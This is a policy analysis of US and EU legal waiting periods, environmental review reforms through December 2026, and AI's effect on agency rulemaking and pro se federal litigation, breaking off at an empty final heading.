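The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law behind notice and comment, sets no length for the comment period. The text in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* only requires agencies to give people "an opportunity to participate". An agency that allowed a single day would risk a lawsuit, but there is no exact minimum to look up. The act does specify a 30-day delay before a rule takes effect, and CustomsMobile's copy, last checked for updates in November 2026, still includes it.

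A tribe's 30-day review period can end early if its preservation officer responds before the deadline. Each period covers one finding, such as whether a road would damage a burial site, and a project can need several findings in a row. Consultation on other subjects often has no set length.

The government can also extend the 30-day wait for a merger by asking for more documents. The companies then have to find and hand over the documents, which can take months, and wait another 30 days. AI could greatly speed up the document search, but it wouldn't shorten either 30-day period.

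The time limit for suing doesn't normally hold up a project, because an agency's decision can take effect while opponents can still challenge it. But a bank may prefer to wait until the 60 days are over before lending for a reactor. Waiting is seldom practical when the limit is six years, so the builder carries the risk of a lawsuit.

### One rule on a calendar

Suppose BLM wants to rewrite its regulation on drilling permits, and the change is "major", which usually means it would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. AI finishes the proposal and supporting analysis on 4 January 2027. It reads the comments, answers them and writes the final rule within minutes of the comment deadline.

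*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper on how the United States could regulate dangerous AI, describes the usual steps. The White House reviews the proposal, the agency publishes it and takes comments, and the White House reviews the final version before publication. Each review can take up to 90 days. The dates below assume a 60-day comment period and ignore weekends and the few days printing takes.

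| Event | If White House review is instant | If each review takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| AI finishes the proposal | 4 January | 4 January |
| BLM publishes it | 4 January | 4 April |
| Comments close | 5 March | 3 June |
| BLM publishes the final rule | 5 March | 1 September |
| Rule takes effect | 4 May | 31 October |
| Total | 120 days | 300 days |

The first column shows the wait that remains when every official works as fast as the software. In those 120 days, an AI running at 50 times human speed would do 16 years' worth of thinking. During the wait in the second column, it would do 41 years' worth. Most of the additional wait comes from a review for which no statute sets a length.

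The 30-day delay doesn't appear separately because it runs inside the 60-day one. The paperwork adds no time either if BLM includes any new form in the proposed rule and takes comments on both together. If it turns out to need another form after the final rule, it has to start a separate clearance. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. The law requires at least 90 days. About 140 of the days they count go to internal approvals and preparing the submission, which AI could help with.

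For a smaller rule, with a 30-day comment period and no major economic effect, the required waiting falls to 60 days. If the rule also lifts a restriction, the 30-day delay before it takes effect doesn't apply, so only the comment period remains. This makes it easier to remove a requirement quickly than to add one.

These legal minimums account for little of today's delay. NuScale's 105-day comment period took up about an eighth of the 29 months between its safety report and the final rule. They would matter much more only if AI or something else removed most of the other 26 months.

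### Explaining, considering and hearing

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the comments people submit and to publish a statement of the rule's "basis and purpose", so it can't simply let the comment period run out and publish what it had already written. Mark and Scher say the agency must respond to every comment, but the Supreme Court, in a 2015 case on mortgage bankers, described the duty as covering only significant comments.

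The explanation also has to be good enough to survive judicial review. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars, because the agency hadn't properly considered requiring airbags alone. A language model could probably have caught that omission. But the explanation also has to be the agency's real one. In 2019 the Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official reason for it appeared contrived. An agency that decides first and then asks AI for a justification runs the same risk.

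In 1936 the Court considered how much of a decision an official must make personally. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock agents in Kansas City without hearing the arguments. "The one who decides must hear," the Court wrote, though it accepted that assistants could sift and analyse the evidence. AI summaries fit fairly well within that ruling, as long as the official then weighs the evidence. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary about how thoroughly he had studied the record. Officials therefore have a duty to consider the evidence, but outsiders will usually find it hard to prove that an official merely clicked "approve".

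Some statutes require a formal hearing, with evidence and a record. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency itself, one or more of its members, or an administrative law judge may preside over these hearings. Congress would probably have to amend the Act before software could preside.

The Constitution can also require a hearing when the government takes away something a person is entitled to. The Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their benefits stop. Six years later it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. Courts decide such cases by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the cost of more procedure. Better AI could weaken the case for a hearing by making the first decision more accurate, or strengthen it by making hearings cheaper.

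### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

These duties existed long before AI. The main rules for federal agencies' own use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to adopt AI faster but attached conditions to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. AI that decides benefits claims, assesses immigrants or helps design infrastructure that would be dangerous if it failed is presumed to be high-impact. Independent regulators such as the NRC have to follow the memorandum too.

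Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone who didn't work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and take feedback from the public. It must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

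The memorandum doesn't set a waiting period or require an official to approve each decision in advance. Agencies do most of the preparation once per system, so an agency could meet all the conditions and still issue instant decisions, with people available to handle appeals. Its chief AI officer can waive a condition in writing if meeting it would increase risks or seriously obstruct critical work, and small pilots are exempt.

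The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a US system like Robodebt, which used a fixed averaging formula, would not have been covered. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a system couldn't win in court just by showing that the agency had skipped the impact assessment.

M-25-21 was still in use in the second half of 2026, but agencies were reading it narrowly. In August the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel office, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reported that this advice depends on an official independently reviewing the data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that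 a tool can heavily influence the outcome and still be exempt from the safeguards.

Under this interpretation, an agency can avoid the conditions on high-impact AI by having an official review every case, but each case then has to wait for that official. To eliminate the queue, the agency has to accept the high-impact label. Having someone glance at each file would be faster, but it wouldn't earn the exemption under a proper reading of the personnel office's wording, because the official's review has to supply the justification for the decision.

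The Department of Homeland Security has gone further with a September 2026 policy that mostly keeps the previous year's rules but lets its chief AI officer waive any of them, including outright prohibitions. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, however. M-25-21 requires agencies to recertify waivers of its own requirements annually and report them to OMB within 30 days, so the department's officer has less freedom than the new policy suggests, at least for high-impact uses.

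### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. Another exception allows automated decisions that a country has authorised by law, with safeguards.

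Germany's administrative procedure act allows software to issue an official decision by itself only if a specific law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. This could cover a German version of the instant solar permit, but not a large environmental review.

A token human signature gives an agency less legal protection in Europe than it might in the United States. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final choice about the loan.

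Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier as part of a larger package called the Digital Omnibus. An early draft from the national governments dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but final talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still listed the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing ban remained in force.

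The EU's AI Act sets requirements, including human oversight, for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

### Are waiting periods obsolete?

A 60-day comment period can seem absurdly long when software sorts 2,500 comments an hour. The delay also hurts the people a rule would help, because they have to wait for its benefits. Mark and Scher add that AI changes so quickly that a safety test could be out of date before the rule requiring it takes effect. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from the usual comment, review and paperwork requirements.

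Their argument is about the danger of acting late, and it would hold even if officials read slowly. The argument from reading speed is weaker, because officials do most of their reading after the 60-day comment period, which is there to give everyone else time to respond. A rancher near a proposed well has to learn about the plan, work out how it could affect her water, talk to the neighbours and perhaps pay for a test. AI can alert her on the first day, explain the proposal and draft her comment. It can't speed up the water test or bring forward next month's council meeting, and neighbours who disagree will need time to settle on a position.

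The waiting period for mergers is a better candidate for shortening than the 60-day delay for major rules. The merger wait mainly gives government lawyers time to read the companies' filings, and the public has no formal part in it. If AI cut that reading to two days, the lawyers could end the wait then, because they already have the power to end it early. The 60-day delay gives Congress a chance to object before a major rule takes effect.

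Nobody has shown that 60 days is the right amount of time to organise an objection. If everyone affected had a good AI assistant, 30 days might offer as much real opportunity as 60 does now. But the people with the most at stake may be the last to have one. A fast agency could also open fifty comment periods at once, and the same residents would have to follow all of them, even without a flood of machine-written comments. There is a reasonable case for shortening the comment period for routine proposals, but AI is not a good reason to abolish it.

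### Who can remove a minimum

Congress can explicitly remove any of the statutory periods in the table. It can also set a deadline too short for the normal procedure, which Mark and Scher say courts and the White House may treat as an implied exemption. The president can change White House review or M-25-21 without Congress, since neither the review order nor the memorandum is a statute.

An agency can choose a shorter comment period within reason, but repealing a finished rule also requires notice and comment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016). An agency must therefore normally go through notice and comment before it can remove a waiting period from its own regulations.

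The good-cause exception is the main way around notice and comment. It applies when the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts say they interpret the exception narrowly, yet agencies use it often. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 GAO survey showing that agencies issued a third of federal rules without advance notice. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted the exception for a rule on revoking the licences of pilots considered security risks, although the government had issued the rule more than a year after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

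A rule can stay in force for more than a year even if the agency wrongly used the good-cause exception to issue it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention required masks on public transport from February 2021 without taking comments. A judge struck the requirement down in April 2022, partly because the agency hadn't justified its claim of good cause, but by then it had been in force for 14 months. Emergency powers can also shorten other reviews, as the Interior Department's procedures did at Velvet-Wood.

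A hearing required by the Constitution is the hardest of these requirements to remove. Congress can change the hearing's form, and a court can then judge whether the new form is fair, but neither an ordinary statute nor an agency's claim of urgency can abolish the right to a hearing.

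## Shorter deadlines and fewer reviews, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, Congress, the White House and the Supreme Court have all cut back American environmental review, mostly without involving AI. The period is therefore a rough natural experiment in how much delay rule changes can remove without new software, though several changes overlapped and the best data end in 2024. By then the median environmental impact statement took up to a year less than in the 2010s, but most of the improvement had come before the new laws. The most dramatic changes are more recent. A uranium mine got its review in 11 days, and a law signed on 3 December 2026 lets a project go ahead while the agency repairs a review that a court has found faulty.

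### How long impact statements take

Two official medians for environmental impact statements, 3.6 years for 2010 to 2017 and 2.2 years for 2024, are often compared, but they have different end points, so the 39% fall they suggest is too large. The older figure, from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2017)* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2018), covers the time from the agency's notice of intent to its signed decision. The newer one stops at the final statement. The council changed the end point because matters unrelated to the environmental analysis can delay a decision, and because the deadline Congress set in 2023 also applies to the final statement. It published enough figures to compare the two periods using the same end point.

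| Years in which agencies finished the statements | Median, notice to final statement | Median, notice to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | 3.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 2021–2024 | 2.4 years | 2.5 years |

On either measure, the fall is between 25% and 30%.

Most of the drop in environmental review times came before Congress set its deadline in June 2023, so the deadline can't explain it. The median time to reach a final environmental impact statement fell from 3.6 years for those finished in 2019 to 2.5 years in 2021. It was 2.5 years again in 2023 and 2.2 in 2024. Even a typical statement finished in 2024 had started in about 2022, before the deadline existed. A White House rule of July 2020, listed in the *NEPA EIS Dashboard*, set a two-year target and may have helped.

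The mix of projects could also matter. Between 2010 and 2017, the median highway statement took 6.9 years to reach a decision, while the median Forest Service statement took 2.9. A year with fewer highway statements will therefore look faster even if nobody works faster. CEQ did not try to separate these causes. It also calculated that the 2024 median was 20% below the 2010 median, which puts the 2010 figure at roughly 2.8 years. The typical review therefore slowed by most of a year during the 2010s and then sped up again, before AI could have had much effect.

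Politicians tend to use a larger number. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) gives a White House figure of 4.5 years for the average review of an energy project. This matches CEQ's average for all statements from 2010 to 2017. A few extreme cases pulled that average up, including two that took 21 and 25 years. The White House figure is about twice the 2024 median and, if the White House took it from CEQ, nearly a decade old.

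CEQ's count stops at the end of 2024. The dashboard includes filings from 2025 and 2026 but lacks start dates for some of them, so any median for those years would be unreliable. Even with complete dates, early results under the 2023 deadline will make reviews seem faster than they are. A statement begun after June 2023 could appear in the 2024 figures only if it took 18 months or less, and slower ones will appear in later years. CEQ suggests a statistical method that also counts reviews still under way.

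Agencies can also do more of the work before the clock starts. Some publish the notice of intent only after they have gathered data and consulted the main parties, and CEQ's 2018 report warns that this makes the official time shorter. A strict deadline gives every agency a reason to do the same. If they did, the measured time would fall, but applicants would wait as long as before.

### The changes of 2023 to 2025

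The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023 gave agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. An agency can extend the deadline for a specified period, and the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains that a project's sponsor can go to court if the agency misses it. In July 2025 Congress let developers pay 125% of the cost of a review to get an impact statement within a year or an assessment within 180 days. Everyone could gain if the agency spends the money on more reviewers, but other applicants will wait longer if it just moves those who pay to the front of the queue.

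In April 2025, on the president's orders, CEQ withdrew the regulations that had governed environmental reviews across the government since the 1970s, leaving agencies with nonbinding guidance. Gerard (2026), in *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI*, a student-written legal analysis published by Georgetown, describes how the Interior Department then changed its reviews. Under rules the department issued in July 2025, BLM broke with a 46-year practice and stopped asking for public comments on some draft impact statements, including those for a mine in Elko County, Nevada, and for oil leases in Alaska's Cook Inlet.

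CEQ's older data give an idea of how much time that can save. From 2010 to 2017, agencies spent on average 58% of the review time going from notice to draft, 32% from draft to final statement and 10% from final statement to decision. They answered comments during the middle stage. Even if dropping the comments removed that whole stage, a 3.6-year review would still take almost two and a half years. The minimum comment period on a draft was only 45 days, so most of the middle stage was work. AI tools for sorting comments could have shortened some of that work without preventing anyone from commenting.

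Moving a project to a lower level of review saves more time than speeding up drafting. Environmental assessments that the Transportation Department began and completed between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average, while the median impact statement of 2024 took 26 months. The projects are different, so a lower level of review would probably not save the full 16 months. But the gap is far larger than the roughly four months that a 15% saving in drafting time could remove. Agencies have also been widening their categorical exclusions to save time, but nobody then studies the excluded projects closely.

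In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway that would carry oil. The Court held 8–0 that the impact statement didn't have to cover the effects of drilling or refining the oil, and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a review should include. The ruling can shorten reviews indirectly, because agencies that expect to win in court have less reason to study every conceivable effect, but any estimate of the months saved is still a guess.

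### Velvet-Wood after the eleven days

The Velvet-Wood uranium mine was the first project to go through Interior's emergency procedures. The government's first argument for the procedures is supply. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called the mine's approval "a turning point in how we secure America's mineral future." The company, Anfield Energy, was also reopening a site that had already produced about 4 million pounds of uranium.

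The 30 tribes that BLM contacted had seven days to respond, and three replied, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Trump fast-tracked permitting a Utah uranium mine in record 11 days*. Fermin Lopez, the historic preservation officer for the Pueblo of Pojoaque, wrote that the office could not review the whole project or offer meaningful consultation. The leaders of the Pueblo of San Felipe stated their "unequivocal opposition". Justin Pidot, a law professor who was CEQ's general counsel under President Biden, called the idea that seven days was enough to meet the government's duty to tribes "laughable".

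The mine plan was over 700 pages long. AI could have summarised it in a minute, but the Ute Mountain Ute Tribe's preservation office also had questions about aquifers and truck routes that only the company or BLM could answer.

Three replies out of 30 doesn't prove that the window was too short, since it isn't clear how many tribes would have answered in the usual 30 days. The experience of Kurt Dongoske, the Zuni preservation officer, suggests that the volume of requests is a separate problem. Dongoske hadn't realised that BLM had made contact. Tribal offices receive many of these requests, and Dongoske, who often hears nothing back after commenting, has to choose which ones are worth the effort. If agencies send out proposals faster, the queue moves to offices like this one, which have fewer people and no power to make the agency wait.

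The emergency procedure still saved Anfield a lot of time. If the review had taken the two years that Northey gave as typical, it would have ended in May 2027, and Utah could have finished its own review in the meantime. Anfield would then have broken ground about 18 months later than it did.

Utah did not give its own approval until October 2025. In February 2026 Anfield reportedly still needed state permits for air and water quality, and in September it was still waiting for the state to approve its water treatment. Anfield also needs a mill to process the ore. It plans to reopen its Shootaring Canyon mill, which is about 180 miles away by road and has been dormant since 1982. Shortly before the 11-day approval, Anfield's chief executive told investors that the company was still working with Utah to upgrade a licence from standby to operational. The emergency procedures did not apply to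 any of these state decisions.

### Slower reviews for wind and solar

While Interior was approving a mine in 11 days, it was adding steps for wind and solar power. A memo of 15 July 2025 required every permitting decision on wind and solar to go through an office close to the secretary. On 1 August, Burgum ordered the department's agencies to disfavour wind and solar because they produce less energy per acre. Gerard argues that the extra steps let Burgum's office hold up permits indefinitely.

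Gerard's example is Jackalope Wind, a project whose environmental review had been stalled since March 2024. The memo can't have caused the first 16 months of that delay, ten of which fell under the previous president, but it helps explain why the project was still waiting in February 2026, when mines were getting through review in weeks.

Both kinds of project needed permission from the same department under the same environmental law, but officials chose which to hurry. Better software would have done little for the ones they didn't want. An AI can finish the analysis, check it and send it to the right official, but the file then waits for a signature that the official may prefer not to give. This sort of delay can also end suddenly if the official is replaced or changes their mind. It is therefore more useful for predicting whose projects would wait than how long a fast AI would wait in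 general.

### Lawsuits over the faster reviews

Opponents went to court over both policies in December 2025. The Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club challenged the Interior rule that let BLM skip comments on draft statements, arguing that NEPA requires a meaningful chance to comment. Gerard thought they would struggle to win after *Seven County*, because the Supreme Court had given agencies so much discretion over their procedures.

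RENEW Northeast and other groups challenged the memo and the order on wind and solar. They argued mainly that Interior's stated reasons were a pretext. That argument didn't depend on NEPA, so *Seven County* was less of an obstacle. A federal court in Massachusetts had also already ruled against the government in a similar case about wind permits. Gerard therefore gave this suit better odds. If Gerard is right, *Seven County* makes it easier to defend a hurried approval than a deliberate delay, which is roughly what supporters of faster permitting would want.

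It is less clear whether shorter reviews get challenged more often. The House Committee on Natural Resources (2025) reported that opponents challenge a higher share of impact statements than of the shorter kinds of review. But agencies write impact statements for the largest and most disputed projects, so the length of the document probably isn't what attracts the lawsuit. A useful comparison would count the lawsuits against similar projects, some reviewed quickly and some slowly. The Velvet-Wood procedure is too new, and the projects that have used it are too unusual, for that comparison.

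The evidence on how long lawsuits take is better, though the two main figures differ widely. Joule Post cites a July 2025 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, of wind and solar projects that had completed full impact statements. Nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects faced a court challenge. Challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, while the others took 38. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours building more energy projects, examined 387 cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years.

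The second figure covers only disputes that reached an appeals court, not those that ended sooner. The 15-month gap in the first study is closer to a typical case, though controversial projects are also slow for other reasons, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, 15 months is more than half the time the median impact statement takes. Until December 2026, an agency that saved six months by writing a thinner review could easily have lost more time than that if it then lost in court because of that review.

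### The law of December 2026

Four senators, two from each party, introduced S. 5653, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on 30 September 2026. The Senate put its text into an unrelated House tax bill and passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The House accepted the Senate's text by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it into law two days later.

The changes to lawsuits over NEPA reviews took effect at once, but the rule on who must have commented applies only where the comment period falls after the signing. The table combines Joule Post's account of the law with a legal memo by an opponent, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026). The memo analysed the bill as introduced.

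| | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone the decision harms, over an issue that anybody raised in comments | Only people who raised the issue themselves and allege direct harm |
| Where a case starts | Usually a district court | The federal appeals court for the project's area |
| If the review is faulty | The court could cancel the approval | The approval stands while the agency corrects the review |
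| Stopping work before a ruling | Possible for a NEPA violation | Not possible for a NEPA violation alone |

The 150-day limit is probably not the change that saves the most time, though it received the most press coverage. Bookbinder thinks the act effectively repeals NEPA, but he doesn't much mind the limit, because people who took part in a review can decide within 150 days whether to sue and usually file as fast as they can. The limit mostly helps the developer's bank, which can wait 150 days to see whether anyone sues but can't wait six years.

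Keeping the approval in force matters more. Until now, a successful lawsuit could stop construction, so the project's schedule depended on the case. Under the new law, construction can continue during a lawsuit over the environmental review, so even a two-year case need not delay the project. Starting in an appeals court also removes a round of litigation. Opponents can still ask a court to halt work under other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, but they must now show a "substantial likelihood" of winning, where a likelihood used to be enough.

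This is a larger cut in delay than anything AI has yet achieved in permitting, but it also means that mistakes may be corrected too late. If a court finds that an agency overlooked serious damage a dam would do to a river, the dam may be finished before the agency has corrected its review. Bookbinder expects agencies to put minimal effort into reviews, since a bad one no longer endangers the project. But according to a footnote in the same memo, judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits, because they knew that the agency would usually correct the paperwork and reach the same decision. If so, the law will save less time and do less harm than its supporters and opponents expect.

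The law will also make it harder to tell whether quick reviews are bad. The number of successful lawsuits was never a good measure of quality, but it was one of the few available. That number should fall regardless of the reviews' quality, because fewer people can sue and they have less to gain from it.

Supporters expect much shorter waits. Jason Grumet, head of the American Clean Power Association, a trade group, said that major projects that used to take six to eight years to permit could now take two to three, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

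Projects often need more than a permit under NEPA. In *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, points out that NEPA covers only projects that need federal land, money or approval. Power plants also have to connect to the grid. Joule Post cites a median of about 4.5 years from the connection request to operation for projects built between 2018 and 2024, and more than eight years in PJM, the grid region that covers much of the mid-Atlantic. The act also has provisions on connection queues, but the grid connection, not the environmental review, will probably determine when many projects can start operating.

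Most Democrats in both chambers voted against the bill. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called it the biggest rollback of environmental protection in modern history. Treisman (2026), in *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill*, reported that historic preservation, public health and tribal groups were also urging the House to improve or reject it. Others doubted that the administration would use it fairly. House Democratic leaders complained that it didn't guarantee that low-carbon projects would go ahead. The Sierra Club liked its renewable energy provisions but objected to giving more power to a president "waging a war on clean energy". The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said that the law would make renewables easier to build. The wind and solar projects held up at Interior will test that claim. Under the act, applicants can sue to enforce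 the new deadlines, which should make it harder for officials to delay a project by not deciding.

### Deadlines for agencies with fewer staff

The act sets deadlines for nearly every stage of a NEPA review and punishes officials who miss them. As Bookbinder describes the bill, senior career officials involved in a late review must spend at least half of their working week resolving the delay. The head of the agency may not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the review and the permits are issued. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a shortage of staff or money does not excuse a delay. Only events such as natural disasters, national emergencies and government shutdowns of more than two weeks do, and the agency has to prove them by clear and convincing evidence.

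These penalties will certainly get attention, but they could also make other cases late. An official who must spend half the week on one overdue review has less time for reviews that were on schedule, and some of those may then miss their deadlines. The rule works well when an agency has neglected a single file, but not when it has too few people.

Agencies have been losing staff. BLM gives staffing as one reason its drilling permits have slowed, but nobody seems to have measured how many days the recent cuts added to reviews. The earlier queue example shows why the effect could be large. If the office that can decide 10 cases a day and receives 9 loses 5% of its staff, the average case takes two days instead of one. If it loses 10%, it can decide only as many cases as it receives, and the backlog tends to keep growing.

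Agencies don't always follow the formula. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost about 500 people and still finished reviews early, helped by new schedules and a narrower scope. Agencies that write impact statements can also save time by studying fewer effects, which has carried less legal risk since *Seven County*. Meeting a deadline this way shortens the applicant's wait by reducing the analysis.

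AI could make up for some of the missing staff. If it reduced the work on each case by 30%, an agency could lose 30% of its staff and still decide cases at the same rate. Applicants would notice no improvement, even though the software worked. This may be the most likely result where politicians treat AI as a reason to cut budgets. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to authorise and then provide the money to rebuild agencies' capacity, because setting a deadline does not give an agency more staff.

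### AI for repealing and writing rules

The new law also requires every federal agency to revise its NEPA procedures within 180 days, by 1 June 2027. Many have only just finished the previous rewrite, which CEQ had wanted by February 2026. Language models do well at jobs like comparing old procedures with a new statute and drafting the changes, and the Trump administration has already tried them on a much larger task.

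In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk first led, had built an AI tool to identify which of about 200,000 federal regulations no statute required. A DOGE presentation proposed eliminating half of the 200,000 by January 2026. The housing department had used the tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places.

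The tool sped up those decisions about which rules to repeal, but that was never the slow part. Repealing a rule normally requires notice and comment. In April 2025 Trump had told agencies to use the good-cause exception to skip that step for rules they considered unlawful, but a court can reject that justification. In November 2025 the government's personnel director told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, and at the end of January 2026 most of the federal rulebook was still in force.

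ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department also planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, had told staff, "We want good enough." A draft was supposed to take about 20 minutes. The department had already used Gemini on an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

"Good enough" is a worrying standard for aviation safety, and a risky one in court, where a judge will ask whether the agency really considered the problem. Drafting to that standard also saves little time. The department's target was 30 days from the idea to a draft ready for White House review, and the writing took up only 20 minutes of that. A major rule would also need the four months of comments and waiting.

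## What cheaper drafting and filing does to courts and agencies

People without lawyers now file nearly twice as many civil lawsuits in US federal courts as they did before 2023, and AI is probably one of the main reasons. The courts have so far become neither slower nor faster, although both sides can now write in minutes what used to take days. Brazil's courts receive far more cases and also use AI. In 2024 they closed more cases than they received, but at that rate the backlog would take about 15 years to clear.

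### What AI makes cheap in a lawsuit

To start a case, a person without a lawyer (a pro se litigant) has to work out whether the law offers a claim, choose the right court, write a complaint, pay a fee and formally notify the other side. A chatbot can help with the first three steps in minutes. It can also read the defendant's motions and draft replies. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) quotes a defence lawyer who was getting answers to her filings within an hour. A chatbot can't pay the fee, find a witness or make the judge rule sooner.

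*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) gives a simple model of the decision to sue. A person gains by suing alone if the value of the claim, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeds the cost of drafting. Suppose a $4,000 claim has a 10% chance of winning, so suing is worth $400 on average. If drafting takes $2,000 worth of effort, the person gives up. If AI cuts that to $100, suing makes sense. But the model leaves out filing fees, and the $405 fee in federal court is itself more than the $400 this person could expect to win. Once drafting is nearly free, the fee becomes one of the main limits on how many people sue.

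A law firm's software can search a client's files, find earlier cases and draft a motion. A lawyer then checks and signs the motion, and is responsible for the result. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 for filing AI-generated errors, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Software is also still unreliable on long assignments. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test of legal agents in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks.

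Cheaper drafting can also make it easier for people to sue agencies over delays. Some immigrants have waited two years or more for the US immigration agency to decide routine applications, and an applicant can ask a federal court to order a decision. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people without lawyers used to bring about 45 cases a year in Vermont's federal court. In fiscal 2024 they brought 1,121, and nearly all of the increase came from suits over delayed immigration applications. Applicants had been sharing instructions online for filing these suits. One described drafting the suit with Microsoft Copilot and paying a lawyer $150 to check it.

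An applicant who wins such an order gets an earlier decision. But the agency doesn't gain any staff, and its lawyers have to answer each suit, so people who don't sue may wait longer.

### More lawsuits, and more paper in each one

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding cases filed by prisoners and mass litigation over products. They matched these cases to 46 million docket entries from 54 of the 94 federal districts. Each entry records an event such as a motion, a reply or a judge's order.

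| Measure | Before AI | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pro se share of cases | about 11% | 16.8% (fiscal 2025) |
| Pro se cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal 2025) |
| Entries in the first 180 days of a pro se case | 16.9 | 23.3 (spring 2025) |
| Entries in the first 180 days of a case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 (spring 2025) |
| Sampled complaints containing AI text | 0.1% | 18% (early 2026) |

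By spring 2025, early docket entries from pro se cases in the average court were 158% above the earlier mean. Entries per case had risen 38%, so most of the increase came from more cases being filed.

Almost all the new pro se litigants were plaintiffs. Cases brought by pro se plaintiffs nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with only a pro se defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. Patent and securities cases hardly changed. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued.

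Pro se cases did not end sooner. Shah and Levy had to correct for unfinished cases to measure this. If half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18, old cases will average 12 months. But among cases filed a year before the data end, only the 6-month ones will have finished, so recent cases will seem to take half as long. Shah and Levy avoided this error by measuring the share of each month's cases that closed within 180 days, excluding cases filed less than 180 days before the data end. That share stayed within its 2015–2019 range. The results were similar at 90 and 365 days, and for cases with lawyers.

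Faster drafting therefore hasn't shortened these lawsuits, even though lawyers have the tools too. Both sides seem to have used some of the time they saved to write more.

The simple queue formula predicts longer waits as more work arrives, but waits haven't lengthened yet. Total civil filings grew by only about 14%, and judges dismiss many pro se cases early, so the courts may have had enough spare capacity to absorb the extra work. But the last group of cases that Shah and Levy could follow for 180 days dates from mid-2025, when docket activity was still rising.

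### How complaints written with AI fare

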